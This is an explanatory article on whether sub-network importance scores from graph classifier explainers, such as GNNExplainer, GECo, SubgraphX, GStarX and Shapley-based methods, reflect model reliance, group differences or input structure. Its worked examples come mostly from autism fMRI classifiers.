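# Do sub-network importance explanations show what a neural classifier uses, or only how its input is structured?

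## What does a sub-network explanation claim?

A graph classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a whole network to a category. The network might be a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, or a brain, with regions as nodes and correlated activity as edges. A neural classifier's calculations are too complex to interpret directly, so researchers use a second procedure, called an explainer, to score parts of the input by how much each contributes to the prediction. In a sub-network explanation, each scored part is a set of nodes and the edges among them.

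Many of these explanations come from brain imaging. *Beyond Anatomy* (Madani, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 200 autistic people and 200 controls from ABIDE, a public collection pooled from many imaging sites. Its baseline classifier correctly classified 44 of the 60 people held out of training (73.3%). An explainer then gave scores of 14.2% to the posterior cingulate cortex and 11.8% to the precuneus, two neighbouring regions towards the back of the brain's midline. Both belong to the default mode network, a group of regions whose activity rises and falls together when a person is at rest.

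### From a scan to a graph

Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen across the brain over several minutes, as a stand-in for neural activity. To turn the recording into a graph, researchers first divide the brain into regions using a fixed map called an atlas. The atlas used for this classifier has 116 regions, and each region yields one signal over time. Researchers then compute the functional connectivity of every pair of regions, which is the Pearson correlation of their two signals (the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations). The 116 regions form 116 × 115 / 2 = 6,670 pairs. Madani and colleagues kept the strongest 20%, about 1,334 pairs, as edges.

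That cut-off is a convention. Some studies reviewed in *The Combination of a Graph Neural Network Technique and Brain Imaging* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) keep every positive correlation, one keeps only correlations above 0.4, and another keeps the top 10% of positive partial correlations. Each rule produces a different graph from the same scan, and so a different list of regions with many neighbours.

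A graph neural network (GNN) processes the graph by message passing. Every region starts with a list of numbers, here its correlations with all 116 regions. In each layer, the network replaces a region's numbers with a mixture of its own and its neighbours'. A simple version of the update for region i is

new value of i = ReLU( W₁ · xᵢ + W₂ · (sum of xⱼ over all neighbours j of i) + b ),

where training sets W₁, W₂ and b, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. After two such layers a region's numbers also carry information from its neighbours' neighbours. The network then averages over all regions and computes a prediction from the average.

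Explanations often give importance for communities of regions instead of single regions. A community is a group of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to the rest of the graph. Neuroscientists usually call these functional networks, such as the visual or the default mode network. *Brain Network Diffusion-Driven fMRI Connectivity Augmentation for Enhanced Autism Spectrum Disorder Diagnosis* (2024) averages region scores within seven standard functional networks and finds that the default mode network scores highest. Bannadabhavi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Community-Aware Transformer for Autism Prediction in fMRI Connectome*, built eight communities into the classifier and measured importance by its attention weights, the learned weights that set how much each region draws on each other region. Those weights were high within the somatomotor network, and for the default mode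 network and two communities linked to it.

### Three readings of "important"

The 2024 diffusion study concludes that the default mode network is "most strongly related to ASD classification" (ASD is autism spectrum disorder). This could mean that altering the connectivity of these regions changes the model's prediction (reliance). It could also mean that these regions connect differently in autistic and non-autistic people (group difference). Or the score could come from the input alone, because these regions stand out in any graph of this kind, regardless of the label or what the model learned (prominence).

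For the posterior cingulate and the precuneus, all three readings are plausible: reliance, group difference and prominence. Madani and colleagues choose reliance, and warn against reading their percentages as effect sizes or as the probability that a region is pathological. Group difference also has support, since Bannadabhavi and colleagues cite numerous earlier studies that report abnormalities in the default mode network. The two regions are also prominent. *A Hybrid CPU-GPU Accelerated Framework for Fast Mapping of High-Resolution Human Brain* maps functional networks at the level of voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan, and finds hubs in both regions at every threshold it uses. It defines a hub as a voxel whose number of edges is more than one standard deviation above the average.

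Some of this prominence comes from how researchers build the graph. Liu and Tian (2014) found in *A Data-Driven Method to Reduce the Impact of Region Size* that ordinary degree counts in voxel graphs depend on the size of the region around a voxel, since voxels in a large region have many edges to one another.

Group differences can be found without a neural model. Lanciano, Bonchi and Gionis (2020), in *Explainable Classification of Brain Networks via Contrast Subgraphs*, compared the brain graphs of 49 autistic children and 52 controls directly. For each pair of regions, they took the share of autistic children whose graph has that edge, then subtracted the share of controls and a fixed penalty to keep the set small. They then searched for the set of regions whose pairs had the highest total. One such set has 15 regions, with 105 possible edges among them, and by their rule a child with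 more than 62 of those edges is probably autistic. This result describes how the two groups of children differ, and it can't describe what a trained network relies on because no network was involved.

An invented example fully distinguishes the readings. Suppose a brain has three communities, P, Q and R, and each scan reduces to one number per community, the mean correlation among its regions.

| Community | Mean, autistic people | Mean, non-autistic people | Weight in the model |
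|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| R | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |

The model was trained on only 20 scans. By chance, R was higher among the autistic people in that sample and Q did not differ, so training put all the weight on R. The model therefore uses R, which is not prominent and does not differ between the groups in the wider population. It does not use Q, even though Q does differ between them. P is prominent, but it does not differ between the groups and the model does not use it. An explainer that only adds up edge weights would rank P first for this model, for a better one, and for an untrained one.

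This model is useless on new people, but the readings can differ for a good model too. An accurate classifier can ignore Q if another community carries the same information. It can also rely on R if R is a suppressor, a feature unrelated to the label that the model uses to cancel noise in another feature.

### How input structure gets into a score

An explainer that only added up edge weights would fool few people into thinking it showed what the classifier uses. Input structure can also shape an explanation less visibly, through how the explainer fills in removed features, how it cuts the graph, and whether it favors well-connected nodes.

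Many explainers test a region by removing it. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* describes an autism study that blanked out one atlas region at a time in every image, and counted the region as important if the classifier's outputs for the two groups then moved significantly closer together. A classifier accepts only complete inputs, so the removed values have to be replaced with others. Marginal filling draws the replacements without regard to the rest of the scan, while conditional filling draws values that fit the remaining regions.

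The choice between marginal and conditional filling can decide whether an unused feature gets credit. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model but scored it with the other features using Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order of adding features. Body mass index scored zero under marginal filling but above zero under conditional filling, because it correlates with features the model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the rule behind such choices is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based explanation. It should matter a good deal in brain graphs, because their edges are themselves correlations.

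When an explanation scores groups of regions, the scores depend on how the regions are grouped. If one region scores 12 and every other region scores 0, a community of three that includes it averages 4, while a community of twelve averages 1, even though the model is the same. A different atlas changes the regions themselves. Madani and colleagues also used an atlas with 39 regions, which gives 741 possible pairs instead of 6,670. Researchers who explain models by community know about this problem but tend to postpone it. *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024), which explains GNNs through communities detected in each graph, leaves sensitivity to the detection algorithm for future work, and Bannadabhavi and colleagues do the same for alternative atlases and partitions.

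A bias toward well-connected nodes can come from the classifier's architecture. In the update formula above, with one number per region, one layer, and no ReLU, region j enters the final average once through its own value and once through each of its neighbours. Its contribution is therefore proportional to xⱼ · (W₁ + W₂ · dⱼ), where dⱼ is its number of neighbours. With both weights at 1, a region with ten neighbours counts 11 times its value and a region with two neighbours counts 3 times. Many GNNs divide each message by the square roots of the two nodes' degrees, which weakens the effect but generally doesn't remove it. A high score for a hub may then describe the model accurately, even though the score comes from the graph's shape and not from anything about autism.

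The explainer can add its own bias to the importance scores. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, applied four explainers to one fixed breast cancer classifier that takes gene activity on a protein network as input. They scored each gene as a possible hub from the importance in its neighbourhood. One explainer, Integrated Gradients, adds up the classifier's sensitivities along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Its ranking of genes followed their degree closely (rank correlation 0.72), although degree explained only about 20% of the variance in the scores. For two of the other explainers, degree explained less than 0.1%. Because the classifier was the same throughout, this difference must come from the explainers. It is an open question how far it carries over to brain graphs,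 which are much smaller and denser.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the trained model relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness because someone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human-made answer keys cannot test it either, because they record what the model should use rather than what it does use.

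Researchers who study brain classifiers nonetheless rely heavily on plausibility. Bannadabhavi and colleagues conclude that their model "correctly" identifies autism-related communities because the result agrees with earlier neuroscience. Vidya, Gupta and colleagues (*Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data*, 2025) also used ABIDE, with a different kind of neural network, and found the visual cortex most important. They cite agreement with genetic and imaging studies as confirmation that their model captured genuine markers of autism.

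So explanations of three ABIDE classifiers stress the default mode network, the somatomotor network and the visual cortex, and each finds support in the literature. All three might be faithful, since different models can rely on different regions. Yet agreement with the literature could hardly have exposed an unfaithful one. Vidya and colleagues' own survey of earlier work connects autism with the frontal and temporal cortex, the amygdala, the cerebellum, the primary visual cortex, and the default mode and salience networks. A map that landed somewhere at random would have had decent odds of a match. (They also retrained the model after removing top-ranked features and compared three ways of preprocessing the scans, which is evidence of a better kind.)

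Judging an explanation by its plausibility can also lead people to reject a faithful one. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that prior knowledge is independent of the model, and that a faithful account of an implausible model will itself look implausible. If a classifier had learned to recognise head movement or the scanner site, an accurate map of what it relied on might look like nonsense to a neuroscientist, who would then wrongly reject it. Madani and colleagues decline to treat familiar anatomical labels as evidence against such confounds.

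Even so, faithfulness is hard to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation is probably unattainable, because any explanation simplifies, and want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

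### Who wants which answer

A developer auditing a classifier and a person it has rejected both want to know which features it relies on, including any it should not use. Chen and colleagues trained a model of loan default and simulated applicants who reset their highest-scoring features to the average, one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster when the scores came from marginal filling, because conditional filling led some applicants to change features that barely affected the model.

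A neuroscientist looking for a biomarker, a measurable sign of a condition, has little interest in any one model. Chen and colleagues imitated that situation with real gene-activity data and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional filling recovered more of the 40 because the model used a few genes from each correlated group, and conditional filling spread importance to the others. Chen and colleagues call the two aims "true to the model" and "true to the data", and think the choice between them should depend on the application.

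That seems right, but a biomarker claim needs more than a different filling rule. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that even a faithful score cannot support scientific discovery unless a high score implies a statistical association between the feature and the condition, and they show that many popular explainers do not guarantee this. A clinician choosing a treatment target needs more than an association, because the target must have a causal effect on the condition. Treating a symptom may change the classifier's output without changing the disorder.

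## How is the importance of a sub-network computed?

Most explainers for graph classifiers run the trained model many times on altered versions of one input. *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) divides this process into three steps: choose which parts of the graph to hide, build an altered graph that the model will accept, and turn the model's outputs into importance scores. The input's structure can affect the scores at each step.

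An invented classifier makes the procedures easier to compare. Its output for one scan depends on three communities, A, B and C. The classifier gives 0.6 if A or B is present, and adds 0.4 if B and C are both present.

| Communities present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

### Deletion and isolation

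The simplest score for a set of nodes S is the drop in output when S is missing:

deletion score of S = f(G) − f(G without S),

where f(G) is the model's probability for the class it predicted from the whole graph G. Deleting C lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.6, so C scores 0.4, and B scores the same. A scores 0, because B still earns the 0.6 that either of them can supply. Deleting A and B together costs the full 1.0, although their separate scores add up to only 0.4.

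Isolation runs the model on S alone and takes f(S) as the score. With this method, A and B each score 0.6 and C scores 0. Isolation can therefore detect a community whose information another community repeats, which deletion misses, but it misses a community that matters only in combination with others.

Both scores also depend on how the explainer represents a missing part. In *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) set the features of missing nodes to zero but keep their edges, on the grounds that graphs are very sensitive to structural changes. A missing region therefore still receives input from its neighbours. Under the message-passing formula given earlier, its value after one layer is ReLU(W₂ · (sum over its neighbours) + b), so in the next layer it passes information between regions that are present.

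Duval and Malliaros instead cut a missing node's edges. This stops the node from relaying information, but it can also prevent a distant node from affecting the prediction if that node is connected to the one being classified only through missing nodes. To fix this, they select one shortest path between the two. Either way, a region's position in the graph affects its score. Other explainers fill in replacement values, and their scores depend on whether the filling is marginal or conditional.

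GECo, the community-based explainer mentioned earlier, relies entirely on isolation. Amato, Calderaro and colleagues (2026), in *GECo*, give the procedure as follows:

1. Run the model on the whole graph and record the predicted class.
2. Divide the graph into communities with a greedy algorithm that looks for high modularity, a measure of how densely nodes connect within their own groups.
3. Run the model on each community alone and record its probability for that class.
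4. Take the mean or median of these probabilities, and keep every community that exceeds it.

The communities GECo keeps form the explanation. In the example, the probabilities for A, B and C are 0.6, 0.6 and 0, with a mean of 0.4, so GECo keeps A and B. Together, A and B give a probability of only 0.6, whereas B and C would give 1.0. GECo can't find the better pair because it never runs the model on two communities at once.

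In GECo, the edges alone determine the communities, and the explanation has to be a union of communities, so the input's structure restricts the possible explanations before the model scores anything. Running the model on each community in isolation also drops every edge between communities, which is a problem if the model relies on those edges. Amato and colleagues defend the design by arguing that message passing makes dense groups influential, and they report that the choice of community-detection algorithm had little effect in their experiments. But their argument is a hypothesis about what models learn, and GECo relies on it without testing it.

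Community size matters too, because the classifier in the experiments averages over all nodes before predicting, and a larger community dilutes the pattern that the model recognises. The cut-off is also relative, so with outputs of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 on four communities, GECo would still return the last two, even though the model barely distinguishes the four.

### Learned masks

An explainer can also let gradient descent choose what to keep. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, give every edge a mask value between 0 and 1, which multiplies the edge's weight. They then look for the subgraph G_S with the highest mutual information with the prediction Y:

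MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S),

where H measures uncertainty in bits or similar units. The model is already trained, so H(Y) is constant, and maximising the mutual information amounts to making the model as certain as possible when it sees only G_S. Since a graph has far too many subgraphs to try, the explainer adjusts a soft mask M to minimise

−log P(y | A ⊙ σ(M), X) + λ · (sum of the mask values).

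Here y is the predicted class, A lists the graph's edges, X holds the node features, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The second term penalises large explanations. A further term pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1, and the explainer finally discards edges with low values. The method replaces an average over many subgraphs with one graph with fractional edge weights, which is strictly valid only if the model is convex. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are not convex, but justify the replacement by the quality of the explanations they obtained.

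Suppose for simplicity that the mask switches whole communities on or off, with a penalty of 0.05 for each one kept. Keeping all three gives a loss of 0.15, since −log 1.0 is zero. Keeping B and C gives 0.10, and keeping A alone gives 0.51 + 0.05 = 0.56 with natural logarithms. The mask therefore keeps B and C and drops A, although A alone takes the output to 0.6. If two communities were fully interchangeable, the mask with the lowest loss would keep only one of them, and which one could depend on the mask's starting values. An edge with a mask value near zero may therefore be one that the model uses but does not need.

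The mask can only weaken existing edges, so it cannot assign importance to a missing edge between two regions, even if the classifier uses that absence as evidence. The mask also gives fractional edges to a model that may have trained only on whole ones, and Duval and Malliaros point out that this can add a meaning that the original graph did not have.

Unconnected pieces of a graph can contribute to the same prediction because of the final averaging. Ying and colleagues note that an explanation of a whole-graph prediction need not be connected. They suggest taking the largest connected piece in fields such as chemistry, where users want one functional group. This makes the explanation easier to read but may discard something the model relies on.

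### Shapley values

Deletion tests a part with everything else present and isolation tests it with everything else absent. The Shapley value averages over every situation in between. With n parts, or players, the value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ over S not containing i of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where v is the value function and |S| is the number of players in the coalition S. The factor in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

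Three communities can be ordered in six ways. B adds 0 in the order A, B, C, because A has already added the 0.6 and C is not yet present. B adds 0.4 in A, C, B and in C, A, B, 0.6 in both orders that start with B, and 1.0 in C, B, A. B's average contribution is 3.0 / 6 = 0.5.

| Community | Deletion | Isolation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

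Only the Shapley values add up to the model's output of 1.0. The three scores describe the same model correctly and still rank the communities differently, so some disagreement between explanations has nothing to do with faithfulness. (In this example each Shapley value is exactly halfway between deletion and isolation. That holds whenever parts interact at most in pairs, and fails once three parts interact.)

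The main difficulty is the amount of computation. With 116 regions as players, there are 2¹¹⁶ coalitions, about 8 × 10³⁴, so explainers either sample coalitions or reduce the number of players. Grouping the regions into ten communities leaves only 1,024 coalitions. Scoring whole communities doesn't divide the credit among the regions inside each one, but a variant of the Shapley value called the Owen value does.

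The formula does not use the graph's edges. Structure enters through the choice of players and through the value function, which must construct an input for every coalition. *Explaining Identity-aware Graph Classifiers through the Language of Motifs* (Perotti, Bajardi and colleagues, 2022) makes the choice of players explicit. Its explainer, GraphSHAP, is for graphs such as brain networks, in which each node stands for the same thing in every graph. The players are motifs, connected subgraphs that an expert supplies or an algorithm finds in the data. To hide a motif, GraphSHAP either removes its edges or toggles them, deleting those that exist and adding those that do not, so that the absence of an edge can also affect the motif's importance.

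Perotti and colleagues tried this on 500 synthetic graphs of 100 nodes each. They inserted six motifs with strengths from 0 to 0.75, which set how reliably each motif appeared with one class. The classifier had an accuracy of 0.79. The average score was 0.0263 for the strongest motif and 0.0009 for the one with no connection to the class. The second weakest motif scored 0.001, hardly different from the unconnected one.

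GraphSHAP scores only the motifs on its list. The rest of the graph stays unchanged in every run, so anything the model uses there is not credited to any motif. If the list consists of patterns that already distinguish the two groups, such as the contrast subgraphs of Lanciano and colleagues, then group differences determine which parts can appear important before the model runs.

### Searching for the best subgraph

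Users who have no list of candidate sub-networks can search for them. SubgraphX, an explainer by Yuan and colleagues, starts with the whole graph and removes one node at a time. If a removal splits the graph, it keeps the largest piece, so every candidate is connected. When it reaches a chosen size, it records the score and starts again with the whole graph. Yuan and colleagues ran 20 rounds in their experiments.

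To decide what to remove next, SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs. At each point it takes the removal with the highest value of

Q + λ · R · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this option),

where Q is the average score of the final subgraphs that earlier rounds reached through this removal, and R is the score of the subgraph it leaves behind. The second term favours promising removals that the search has rarely tried. Each score is a sampled Shapley value in which the whole candidate subgraph is one player and each remaining node is another.

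SubgraphX saves time by counting only players within L steps of the candidate, where L is the number of layers in the GNN, because message passing carries information no further. On 50 molecules averaging 25 atoms, this cut the average time per molecule from 865 to 78 seconds, and the explanations were about as good (0.55 against 0.53 on a deletion score).

It would save much less on a brain graph. In a random graph of 116 nodes with a fifth of all possible edges, over 99% of pairs lie within two steps of each other. The reasoning is also incomplete for classifiers of whole graphs, because a nonlinear layer after the final averaging can combine information from nodes too far apart to exchange messages.

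Node degree also affects the search. At each step, SubgraphX considers removing only 12 nodes, either those with the fewest neighbours or those with the most. Starting with the low-degree nodes gave a deletion score of 0.66 in 107 seconds, while starting with the high-degree nodes gave 0.61 in 22 seconds. Yuan and colleagues used the low-degree order for every model but one. In a graph of 116 regions, that order would keep hubs from being removed until late in the search, which gives them an advantage unrelated to the model.

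### Letting the graph decide which coalitions count

A Shapley value gives the same weight to all coalitions of the same size, whether or not their members are connected. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GStarX*, consider this a mistake for graphs. In their example, a parser has turned a film review containing "good-natured and not a bad way to spend an hour" into a graph of words, where "not" connects to "good" only through "bad". A Shapley calculation still runs the model on "not" and "good" together without "bad", which lowers the score of "good" for a reason unrelated to the sentence.

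Game theorists had already worked on cooperation that depends on a network. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of an altered game, in which a coalition earns only what its connected pieces earn separately:

v_G(S) = Σ v(T), over the connected pieces T of S.

For a node at the end of a three-node chain, the ordinary Shapley weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining the middle node, 1/6 for joining the far node and 1/3 for joining both. The Myerson value moves the 1/6 for joining the far node to the case of joining nobody, so the weights become 1/2, 1/6, 0 and 1/3.

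Zhang and colleagues prefer a different rule, the Hamiache–Navarro (HN) value. One objection they raise to Myerson is that removing an edge changes the value of the nodes at its two ends by equal amounts, even when one is a hub and the other has no other neighbour. The HN value repeatedly adds to each connected coalition a share τ of the surplus it could create with its neighbours:

new v(S) = v(S) + τ · Σ over neighbours j of S of [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) − v({j}) ].

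If a coalition is split into disconnected pieces, its value is the sum of the values of those pieces. The coalition values eventually converge, and a node's score is the value it then has as a coalition of one. In the film review, this method gave "good" a normalised score of 0.1152, compared with 0.0371 under a Shapley-based explainer.

The result looks more sensible for the sentence, but the approach can credit a node for its position alone. For example, if three regions form a chain, 1–2–3, and a model outputs 1 when regions 1 and 3 are both present and 0 otherwise, region 2 never changes the output.

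| Region | Shapley | Myerson | HN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Under Myerson's rule, regions 1 and 3 get no credit as a pair because they are not connected, so region 2 appears to complete the coalition. Region 2 also gets the highest HN value. If the model needed region 2 to carry messages between the other two, its output would fall when region 2 was missing, and the ordinary Shapley value would already give region 2 credit. A better argument for these rules is that disconnected coalitions produce odd inputs on which the model's output means little. But if we want to know what the model relies on, that seems a reason to choose the replacement inputs more carefully, not to assume in advance that unconnected regions can't work together.

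### Shapley values for an autism classifier

*Efficient Interpretation of Deep Learning Models Using Graph Structure* (Li, Dvornek and colleagues, 2018) used graph structure in this way on brain scans several years before GStarX. The scans were taken while 82 autistic children and 48 controls of matching age and IQ did a task on perceiving biological motion. The classifier was a three-dimensional convolutional network that took as input images of the mean and standard deviation of each voxel over short windows of time. It was trained on 80% of the data and reached 85.7% accuracy on the 10% used for testing.

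They wanted scores for 116 atlas regions, and measured what the model loses when a set of regions S is unknown:

v(S) = Σ over labels y of p(y | X) · log₂ [ p(y | X) / p(y | X without S) ].

This measures, in bits, how much worse the model's prediction gets. It counts removals instead of the additions used in the earlier formula, but the Shapley value is the same.

Their reason for using coalitions at all is a small example with the logical function OR. A model outputs 1 if either of two inputs is 1, and the case to explain has both inputs equal to 1. If only the first input is unknown, the second still guarantees the answer, so v({1}) = 0. By the same argument v({2}) = 0. Deleting one feature at a time therefore scores both as useless. If both are unknown, three of the four possible combinations still give 1, so the model's probability falls to 3/4 and v({1, 2}) = log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits.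 The Shapley value is then

φ₁ = ½ · (v({1}) − 0) + ½ · (v({1, 2}) − v({2})) = ½ · 0 + ½ · 0.415 = 0.21,

and the second input gets the same. Brain regions often repeat one another's information, so the problem is a realistic one.

Li and colleagues offer two ways to avoid evaluating all 2¹¹⁶ coalitions. Both count two regions as neighbours if the correlation between them is above the average. C-SVE (centralized Shapley value explanation) lets a region form coalitions only with its direct neighbours and leaves the rest of the brain in place. H-SVE (hierarchical Shapley value explanation) first divides the regions into communities, ten in this case, using the same kind of greedy modularity search as GECo. It then computes Shapley values inside each community and treats everything outside that community as unknown.

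Only the explainer uses this graph; the classifier never received it. Graph distance arguably limits how information flows through a GNN, but correlation places no such limit on a convolutional network that classifies images.

To check the scores, Li and colleagues removed the regions each method scored highest and measured how far the prediction fell on the test scans.

| Method | Drop in probability (standard deviation) | Drop in accuracy |
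|---|---|---|
| C-SVE | 0.720 (0.221) | 0.714 |
| H-SVE | 0.693 (0.144) | 0.714 |
| One region at a time | 0.335 (0.060) | 0.428 |

Measured by the drop in probability, both coalition methods did about twice as well as single regions. But the test set contained only seven autistic children. The drops in accuracy equal 5/7 and 3/7, so if they were calculated on those seven, the difference is two children.

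The comparison may also remove more of the brain for some methods than for others. For each method, Li and colleagues removed regions in order of importance until those regions made up 50% of the total positive score. If one method gives a single region 50 points out of 100 and another gives ten regions 10 points each, the test removes one region for the first method and five for the second. Removing more of the brain tends to change the prediction more. Li and colleagues do not report how many regions or voxels they removed for each method, or what happens after removing the same amount at random.

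This worry is serious in their experiment with handwritten digits, where C-SVE and H-SVE spread importance over more pixels, as Li and colleagues observe. Removing the pixels that held 90% of the importance score lowered the probability by 0.894 for C-SVE and 0.909 for H-SVE, against 0.204 for the single-region method. Some of that difference probably comes from better explanations and some from larger deletions, but the results don't separate the two.

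The definition uses conditional filling, but the sampling algorithm uses marginal filling, copying the missing values from a random training case. Li and colleagues computed the brain scores by sampling, so those scores are based on a different value function from the one in their theorems.

They have some evidence that the scores depend on the model. When they explained a random forest trained on connectivity from the same children, the top ten regions differed from those of the convolutional network, which they suggest is because their methods interpret the model and not the data. They also note that the difference could have arisen because the two models had different inputs and accuracy, and because the explanations covered different children.

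### Independent regions can still interact

Li and colleagues give two theorems to justify ignoring most coalitions. In Theorem 3, they claim that H-SVE equals the full Shapley value if the communities are statistically independent of one another. This is false, and a counterexample needs only two fair, independent bits.

An XOR model outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1. Suppose each bit is in its own community and the input is (1, 0). If either bit is unknown, the model's probability for the correct answer falls from 1 to 1/2, a loss of one bit of information. The loss is the same if both are unknown. The full Shapley value is therefore ½ · 1 + ½ · (1 − 1) = ½ bit for each. H-SVE evaluates each community with the other unknown, so the probability is already 1/2 and removing the remaining input bit doesn't change it. H-SVE therefore scores both communities zero, even though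 the model's output depends entirely on them.

The OR example fails as well once its two inputs are in separate communities. With no link between the inputs, C-SVE goes wrong too, because it reduces to deleting one region at a time:

| Score of each input, in bits | Full Shapley | C-SVE | H-SVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR, input (1, 1) | 0.21 | 0 | 0.42 |
| XOR, input (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Li and colleagues prove only Theorem 2, about C-SVE, and say that the proof of Theorem 3 is similar. But Theorem 2 also requires a region to be independent of everything outside its neighbourhood, given any of its neighbours, and to remain so once the label is known. The last steps of the proof in their appendix rely on this condition. XOR violates it because, if the label is 1 and the first bit is 1, the second bit must be 0.

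With the extra condition, Theorem 2 holds but applies to few cases. Suppose two unlinked regions are each highly active in 80% of autistic children and 20% of controls, and are independent within each group. In a sample with equal numbers of both groups, both regions are highly active in 34% of children, compared with the 25% expected if they were independent overall. The shared label therefore gives them a correlation of 0.36. With two classes, a region and the rest of the brain beyond its neighbours can meet both conditions only if one of these two parts of the brain carries no information about the label on its own. This excludes most cases where someone would want to compare distant regions.

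The approximations could still work tolerably in practice. C-SVE and H-SVE agreed on 19 of the top 20 regions for the convolutional network. Since they err in opposite directions in the examples above, this agreement is mild evidence that the top of the list does not depend on the restriction. Their rank correlation over all 116 regions was 0.58, so the choice of coalitions matters a good deal further down the list.

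Li and colleagues support the independence assumption by pointing to the low correlation between unlinked regions. But this correlation describes the scans, and neither a low nor a high value shows whether the model treats those regions separately or combines them. Testing that requires running the model with one region deleted, both when the other is present and when it is missing, to see whether the effect of the deletion changes. In the XOR case, deleting the first bit loses one bit of information when the second is known and none when it is not.

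## What do correlations between regions do to the scores?

When two regions are correlated, a model can often predict well from one of them and ignore the other. Whether the ignored region still gets credit depends on whether the filling is marginal or conditional. Correlation can also make a region that has nothing to do with the condition useful to a model. Researchers disagree about whether a high score for such a region is an error.

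### Credit for a region the model ignores

Suppose a model receives the activity of two regions, A and B, and outputs A's value without using B. Both values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is r. In the scan we want to explain, A and B both equal 1.

The Shapley values depend on the model's expected output for each set of regions. Marginal and conditional filling give different expected outputs only when B is present and A is missing. Marginal filling then gives 0, the average of A over all scans, while conditional filling gives r, the average of A over scans where B = 1.

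| Regions present | none | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal filling | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional filling | 0 | 1 | r | 1 |

With marginal filling, A scores 1 and B scores 0. With conditional filling,

score of A = ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − r) = 1 − r/2,

score of B = ½ · (r − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = r/2.

At r = 0.8, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4, although changing B would never change the output. All of B's score comes from the case where A is missing and is filled in based on B. Deleting B from the complete scan does not change the output under either filling method, while keeping only B gives it a score of 0.8 under conditional filling.

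Conditional filling also shrinks the difference between the scores of two regions that the model uses. Chen and colleagues simulated a linear model that outputs x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ for an input where all three features equal 1. When the features are independent, the scores are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, their conditional scores become 2.4 and 2.6. Their marginal scores stay at 2 and 3, because marginal filling gives each feature of a linear model a score equal to its weight times its distance from its average.

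### Scans that could not exist

Marginal filling gives B the right score in this example, but it runs the model on unusual inputs. When A is 1 and r is 0.8, B falls below −1 in about 0.1% of real scans, but marginal filling draws such a value 16% of the time. This doesn't affect the score here because the model ignores B, but a neural network might respond to the mismatch between A and B in ways it wasn't trained to.

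Some of the combinations are impossible, not just rare. If regions A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. An explainer that replaces the A–C correlation with 0.2 from another person's scan creates a graph that no recording could produce. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example, in which one input is always the product of two others and marginal filling almost always breaks that rule.

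If A and B are perfectly correlated, with equal values in every scan, the three models below give identical outputs for everyone.

| Model's formula | Marginal score of A | Marginal score of B | Conditional score of A | Conditional score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11A − 10B | 11 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The marginal scores correctly describe three different formulas. But the formulas fit the training data equally well, so which one a network learns may depend on its starting weights. The conditional scores are the same for all three models, so they can't show which region each model uses.

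Someone could exploit this sensitivity. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers built models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that a popular explainer generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

### Which filling is right?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal filling on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers that an algorithm receives as inputs. Two real features may influence each other or have a common cause, but the algorithm's inputs cause its output, and anyone can change one input without changing the rest. Janzing and colleagues define an input's relevance as its effect on the output under that kind of change, which marginal filling measures. Marginal filling breaks the correlations between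 kept and removed inputs but preserves those among the removed inputs.

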